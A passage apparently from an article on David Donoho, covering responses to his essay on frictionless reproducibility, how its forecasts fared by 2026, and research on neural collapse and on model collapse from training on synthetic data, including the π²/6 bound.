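The journal published 16 discussions of the essay, listed in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, a post on the Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Gelman's own contribution, *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning* (2024), agreed that open practices speed up research but warned that scientists can work openly and in good faith and still get results that others cannot replicate. Gelman added that computer science labs are under pressure to report a breakthrough at every conference, and that one way to do so is to tune a method to a single problem and leave out the details. He doubted that Donoho really believed everything in the essay, such as the approving remark that only projects with all three practices are "truly empirical science". By that standard, hardly any science before the last few decades would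 count. The objection is fair, but Donoho's argument about speed does not depend on the remark.

Bin Yu's discussion was about what should come after computational reproducibility. Rerunning the same code on the same data will repeat any error in either. Xihong Lin of Harvard gave an example at a 2024 town hall, the transcript of which was published as *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026). About 86% of studies linking genes to disease used European populations. Risk scores based on such studies are about half as accurate for Asian populations and a quarter as accurate for African ones. A leaderboard that used only European data would not reveal these differences in accuracy.

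Keyon Vafa asked whether causal inference is compatible with frictionless reproducibility. A challenge needs correct answers to score against. To know what a drug did for one patient, the organizers would have to see what happened to that patient both with and without it, which is impossible. They can simulate patients instead. Stephen Ruberg, another discussant, did this with colleagues for a contest to identify groups of patients within clinical trials. The contest offered a first prize of $30,000 and drew more than 100 competitors. But a method that succeeds on simulated patients may fail on real ones if the simulation doesn't resemble them.

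Benjamin Recht's contribution dealt with the mechanics of frictionless reproducibility. A year later, in *Metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) agreed that machine learning has thrived on it, but complained that many people around the field would rather develop more statistical tests than find out why it works so well. He also pointed to a limit on what researchers can learn from "open" models. A company may publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, without disclosing the training data, so researchers who adapt the model cannot tell what it was already trained on.

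Donoho had already answered some critics in October 2023, in the comments on Gelman's (2023) post *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms*. One reader attributed progress mainly to computing power, larger datasets and the nature of the problems. Donoho replied that challenges had produced advances for decades without brutal scaling, and that the head of an internet giant would love the scaling story because it implied a near-monopoly. The historical point is the better argument, since the scaling story could be true even if it benefits such a company.

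One reader, a data scientist in industry, complained that colleagues choose tools because they are easy to use, whether or not they work. The reader cited Prophet, a very popular forecasting package, and said it does badly in accuracy comparisons. Donoho agreed, saying that sharing data and code is not enough and that steady improvement comes only where there is a defined task and a challenge. This is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it makes Seurat a weaker example, because Seurat also spread through convenience.

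Other readers found Donoho naive about money and power, since companies can profit by keeping advances to themselves and privacy law restricts the sharing of medical data. One reader, commenting on the list of discussions, said that Donoho (2024) emphasized the social and community side of data science in *Rejoinder to Discussion of "Data Science at the Singularity"*, but thought he still underestimated the commercial and legal obstacles.

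At the town hall, Donoho mostly discussed the future of statistics and did not mention AI catastrophe or the cost of scaling. He called nearly every point made by the computer scientist Eric Xing "solid gold". Xing had told the audience that a procedure that works reliably counts as knowledge even without a mathematical proof. Donoho then suggested that smartphones were ending the age of print, and that mathematics and statistics belonged to that age. In the 2023 essay he had already described Stanford students who disliked a foundational statistics paper because its theoretical model gave them nothing to tweak, and he had warned of "de-skilling". He also discussed trustworthy AI with the Berkeley computer scientist Michael I. Jordan in a webinar organized by COPSS and NISS, the National Institute of Statistical Sciences.

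### The forecasts in 2026

Donoho's emphasis on ideas has held up fairly well. In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" by the same Jared Kaplan, now its chief science officer. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Donoho wrote, are about 2 × 10²⁵, so those Claude models needed less than five times as much. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so ideas and computation are less opposed than Donoho suggested.

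Donoho was less successful in predicting who would benefit. He expected closed labs to have only a temporary advantage, with others "very soon" surpassing each lab's achievements. Three years later, the strongest models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which do not share them. The best models with open weights are only some months behind, but many come without their training data, so they are not frictionlessly reproducible by Donoho's definition. Closed labs can also share data, code and scored tests among their own staff. If that is part of their success, these practices may speed up research as Donoho argues, even when they are not public.

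The claim about incremental gains looks weaker since November 2026, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof does not contradict Donoho's claim, which covered only programs that vary existing methods. But he offered that claim as a reply to Good, who was writing about machines that can do all kinds of intellectual work. AI that contributes to such a proof can do far more than adjust settings, and it is no longer safe to assume that people will supply all the ideas. Still, the proof is not an intelligence explosion, which would require AI to keep designing better AI.

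Influencers can no longer be the main explanation for public concern about AI, if they ever were. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also wants labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would slow the process Good described.

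Donoho's suspicion of company publicity resembles a recent charge by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026), meaning that established companies want rules that protect them from competitors. That is possible, since a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one. But the rules would bind Anthropic too, and it has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The delay is too short to prove much about the company's motives. A rule that helps Anthropic commercially could also reduce a real danger, so the charge of self-interest does not refute the argument about risk.

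## Research on deep learning: neural collapse and model collapse

Donoho has worked on two largely unrelated phenomena in deep learning, neural collapse and model collapse. Neural collapse is a simple geometric pattern that a classifier's last layer approaches late in training, and it usually accompanies better accuracy. Model collapse is the decline in a model's quality that can result from training on earlier models' output.

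### Neural collapse

A neural network that classifies images turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer uses the features to pick a class. Researchers often keep training a network after it classifies nearly every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks this way, covering three architectures and seven image datasets. The networks approached the same geometric arrangement, even though they had more than enough adjustable weights to memorize their data and could have ended up in many different states. The features of all training images in a class converged to the class average. The class averages, measured from the overall average, became equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between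 any two of them approached −1/(C − 1), which gives an angle of 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. The last layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's average, and the network came to pick the class whose average was nearest to the image's features.

Accuracy on new images rose during this late phase in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, though the median gain was only about 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, the hardest dataset, two of the three networks became less accurate. The networks also became harder to fool with small changes to an image. These gains appeared alongside the geometry, but the geometry may not have caused them. Papyan and colleagues proved that the first two parts of the pattern imply the alignment of the weights and the nearest-average rule. In 2025 Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved that certain wide networks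 reach neural collapse when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

### The fear of model collapse

In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues asked what would happen to language models once earlier models had written much of the text online. They introduced the term model collapse and published a version of the work in *Nature* in 2024. They defined early collapse as a model's loss of information about rare cases, and late collapse as the stage when its output no longer resembles the original data.

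Rare cases disappear because a model learns from a finite sample. Suppose 1% of a model's output concerns an unusual topic, and its successor is trained on 100 examples of that output. There is a 37% chance that none of the examples covers the topic. If so, the successor cannot learn about it, and neither can any later model that is trained only on the successor's output.

Shumailov and colleagues considered fitting a bell curve to data, drawing a new sample of the same size from the curve, fitting another curve to that sample, and so on. They proved that the curve's width shrinks toward zero, while the expected squared error of its center grows without limit.

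They also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text and then trained each successor on the previous model's output. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that the models' error in predicting real text rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models also wrote passages that the original would never have produced.

### Replacing data or accumulating it

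In most of the early experiments on model collapse, each generation's data replaced all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer, Donoho and 11 others thought this unrealistic, since old text stays online when new text appears. They compared training successive models on only the newest data ("replace") with training them on the old data plus the new synthetic data ("accumulate").

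For language they used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with about 470 million tokens (words or pieces of words). In each generation they trained a new model from scratch and had it write a dataset as large as the original. The models had between 9 million and about 125 million parameters, small enough to train many times. The table gives their loss on stories held out of training (lower is better).

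| Model | First generation | Fourth generation, accumulate | Fourth generation, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

After ten generations of replacement, the smallest model's loss had reached 2.91. A loss of 1.82 is like choosing among about 6 equally likely next tokens, and 2.91 is like choosing among about 18.

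Accumulating data gives later models more to train on, which alone might explain the difference. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained each generation on a purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate. The smallest model's loss still rose, to 2.18 in the fourth generation, so keeping the older data helped. Extra training probably explains why the accumulating models beat the first generation, which trained on each story only once.

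GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in TinyStories, so even the "real" data were synthetic. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, but human writing is much more varied than these stories and contains more rare material that a model could lose.

The team also tested models that generate the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. When the team added each generation's synthetic data to the existing data, the models' error stayed roughly constant over eight generations. When the new data replaced the old, the error jumped in the first synthetic generation and then changed little, rather than rising steadily as the word "collapse" suggests.

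The results for images fit the team's conclusion less well. When models of celebrity faces trained only on their predecessors' output, they eventually generated essentially the same face every time. Accumulating data prevented this, but the error still rose slowly from one generation to the next, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the generated faces. The models could reconstruct glasses from a photograph, so they had not completely lost the ability to depict them. But a gradual loss of unusual details is close to what Shumailov and colleagues called early collapse.

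### The π²/6 bound

Gerstgrasser and colleagues used the linear model to explain the difference between the two methods, building on earlier calculations by Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe. The first generation uses least squares to fit T real observations with d inputs each. It then creates T synthetic outcomes by predicting from the same inputs and adding fresh noise of variance σ². Later generations do the same.

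Let w be the true weights and wₙ the weights that generation n estimates. Let eₙ be the error that the noise in the nth dataset causes on its own. With replacement, each generation inherits its predecessor's estimate and adds a new error:

wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ = w + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The errors are independent and average zero, so their expected squares add up. After n generations, the total expected squared error is n times that of the first generation.

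With accumulation, the model fits n datasets that have the same inputs, and least squares then gives the average of the n separate fits. The first n − 1 fits average to wₙ₋₁, and the fit to the newest dataset is wₙ₋₁ + eₙ. Therefore:

wₙ = [(n − 1)wₙ₋₁ + wₙ₋₁ + eₙ] / n = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

The noise from generation i is diluted to 1/i, so its squared effect is 1/i², and the total is:

error after n generations = first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

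The sum in parentheses never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, even though the share of real data falls toward zero.

The first generation's error is σ²d/(T − d − 1), which equals 0.1 when σ² = 1, d = 100 and T = 1,101. After ten generations, the error is 1.0 if new data replace the earlier data and 0.155 if they are added to them. In the second case, the error never exceeds 0.165, however many generations follow.

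Purely synthetic datasets that grow by T observations per generation give an error of 0.293 after ten generations. The sum is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) proved that, for a broad class of models, sample sizes must grow faster than linearly for purely synthetic training to avoid collapse. For example, when the task is to estimate the mean of a bell curve, doubling the sample each generation keeps the error below twice the first generation's. They also found that biased estimates require even faster growth.

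Bias is a problem for accumulation too, because the π²/6 bound assumes that errors average zero. If every generation made the same mistake, the contributions would add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and the error would grow without limit. Such a bias may explain why the face models' error kept rising, though the experiment did not test for it.

### Extending the bound to other models

In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, Dey and Donoho (2024) extended the bound for linear regression to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, which predicts the probability of an outcome such as whether a patient has a disease. Their proof relies on the estimation errors of all these models approximately following a bell curve in large samples. The same recursion then applies, and each generation's noise is diluted in the same way.

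They also expressed the bound as an equivalent number of real records. Someone who starts with 1,000 real records and keeps adding synthetic ones will always have an estimate at least as accurate as one from about 608 real records alone, since 6/π² is about 0.608. If each generation of synthetic data replaces the earlier data instead, the equivalent falls to 100 records after ten generations and continues toward zero.

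The theorem assumes that the real data follow the chosen type of model and that the sample is large compared with a fixed number of parameters. Neither assumption fits large language models well. Dey and Donoho point out that the last layer of a modern network is often a model of the kind they study, but their theorem does not cover the training of the layers below it. In their experiments, accumulation clearly beat replacement for logistic regression on four small datasets, including medical records and the Titanic passenger list. When they classified photographs using features from pretrained networks, the loss rose with both methods, but more slowly with accumulation.

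### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion: if even 1% of the training data is synthetic, a model can stop improving as its training set grows. They also analyzed linear models, but mainly studied a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. A share p of the n observations is synthetic and comes from a model with the wrong weights. If c² is the average squared gap between that model's predictions and the correct ones, the error for large n is about:

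σ²d/n + p²c²

More data reduces the first term, which comes from noise, but not the second. Fitting the mixture gives roughly an average of the right and wrong weights, with a fraction p coming from the wrong ones.

Suppose again that σ² = 1 and d = 100, and let c² = 1. If 10% of the data is synthetic, the error cannot fall below 0.01. Noise alone causes that much error at 10,000 observations, so collecting many more helps little. If 1% is synthetic, the minimum error is 0.0001, which is what noise alone causes at a million observations. The theorem holds for any fixed share of synthetic data, but a small share does little harm until the dataset is very large.

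This theorem is compatible with the π²/6 bound. In the accumulation example, the error rose from 0.1 to 0.155 while the dataset grew tenfold, whereas ten times as much real data would have cut it to about 0.009. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count this as avoiding collapse because the error stays bounded, while Dohmatob and colleagues would count it as collapse because more data no longer improves the model.

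There is also a real disagreement about the future, which depends on how c² changes. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the quality of synthetic data fixed while the amount of data grows. If better models produce better synthetic data, c² shrinks and the floor falls. Better models seem likely to reduce errors caused by small samples, but less likely to reduce mistakes that successive models share.

Their experiments support the theory only in part. The performance of small networks that recognize handwritten digits leveled off as predicted. In a test with GPT-2 models and children's stories, good synthetic data slowed improvement but did not stop it, although the researchers expected a plateau eventually.

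### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same figure. In an experiment by Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, the error of an image generator trained on accumulating data doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. Alemohammad's team called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

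Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic forecasts rest on unrealistic assumptions, especially that all old data is deleted. They add that even if new data did replace the old, the number of generations before models collapsed to a single output would grow with the size of the dataset, and modern datasets contain trillions of tokens. But rare material can vanish long before then, and they expect models to lose some of it. This concession is more telling because three of the four authors had written papers on accumulation with Donoho and so are not neutral.

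Researchers still describe the problem in different ways. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that a model in a self-consuming cycle will ultimately collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) is more cautious, saying that careful accumulation can avoid catastrophe but that synthetic data still makes it harder for models to improve with scale. This second account fits the results better, because the cycles that clearly collapse are the ones that discard the real data.

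### Limited computing power and better synthetic data

Accumulation is also unrealistic in one respect, because the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first and so needs about ten times as much computation. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), including Donoho, therefore tested a compromise in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. In five settings, ranging from bell curves to language models, the error was higher than with full accumulation but lower than with replacement, and it usually leveled off. Dey and Donoho saw the same pattern in a simulation of 100 generations, but could not tell whether the error had stopped rising or was still rising slowly.

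Kazdan and colleagues also tested when adding synthetic data helps. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, on different mixtures of real and synthetic answers to users' requests. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones improved the model. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always made it worse, and a purely real dataset could beat a mixed one with ten times as many real examples. This supports the warning from Dohmatob and colleagues that mixing in synthetic data can harm a model even when it doesn't collapse. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues likewise found that language models did worse as the synthetic share of their training text rose, in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, presented in 2025.

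AI companies filter synthetic data for quality, which none of these experiments did, so synthetic data may be much more useful in practice. According to *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, a 2026 conference paper, repeated training on synthetic data does not cause collapse if an outside verifier checks the data. The verifier can be a person or a better model, and it helps by adding information that the model being trained lacks. The strongest models have no better model to check their data, so the new information has to come from people or from objective tests, such as running code the model has written.
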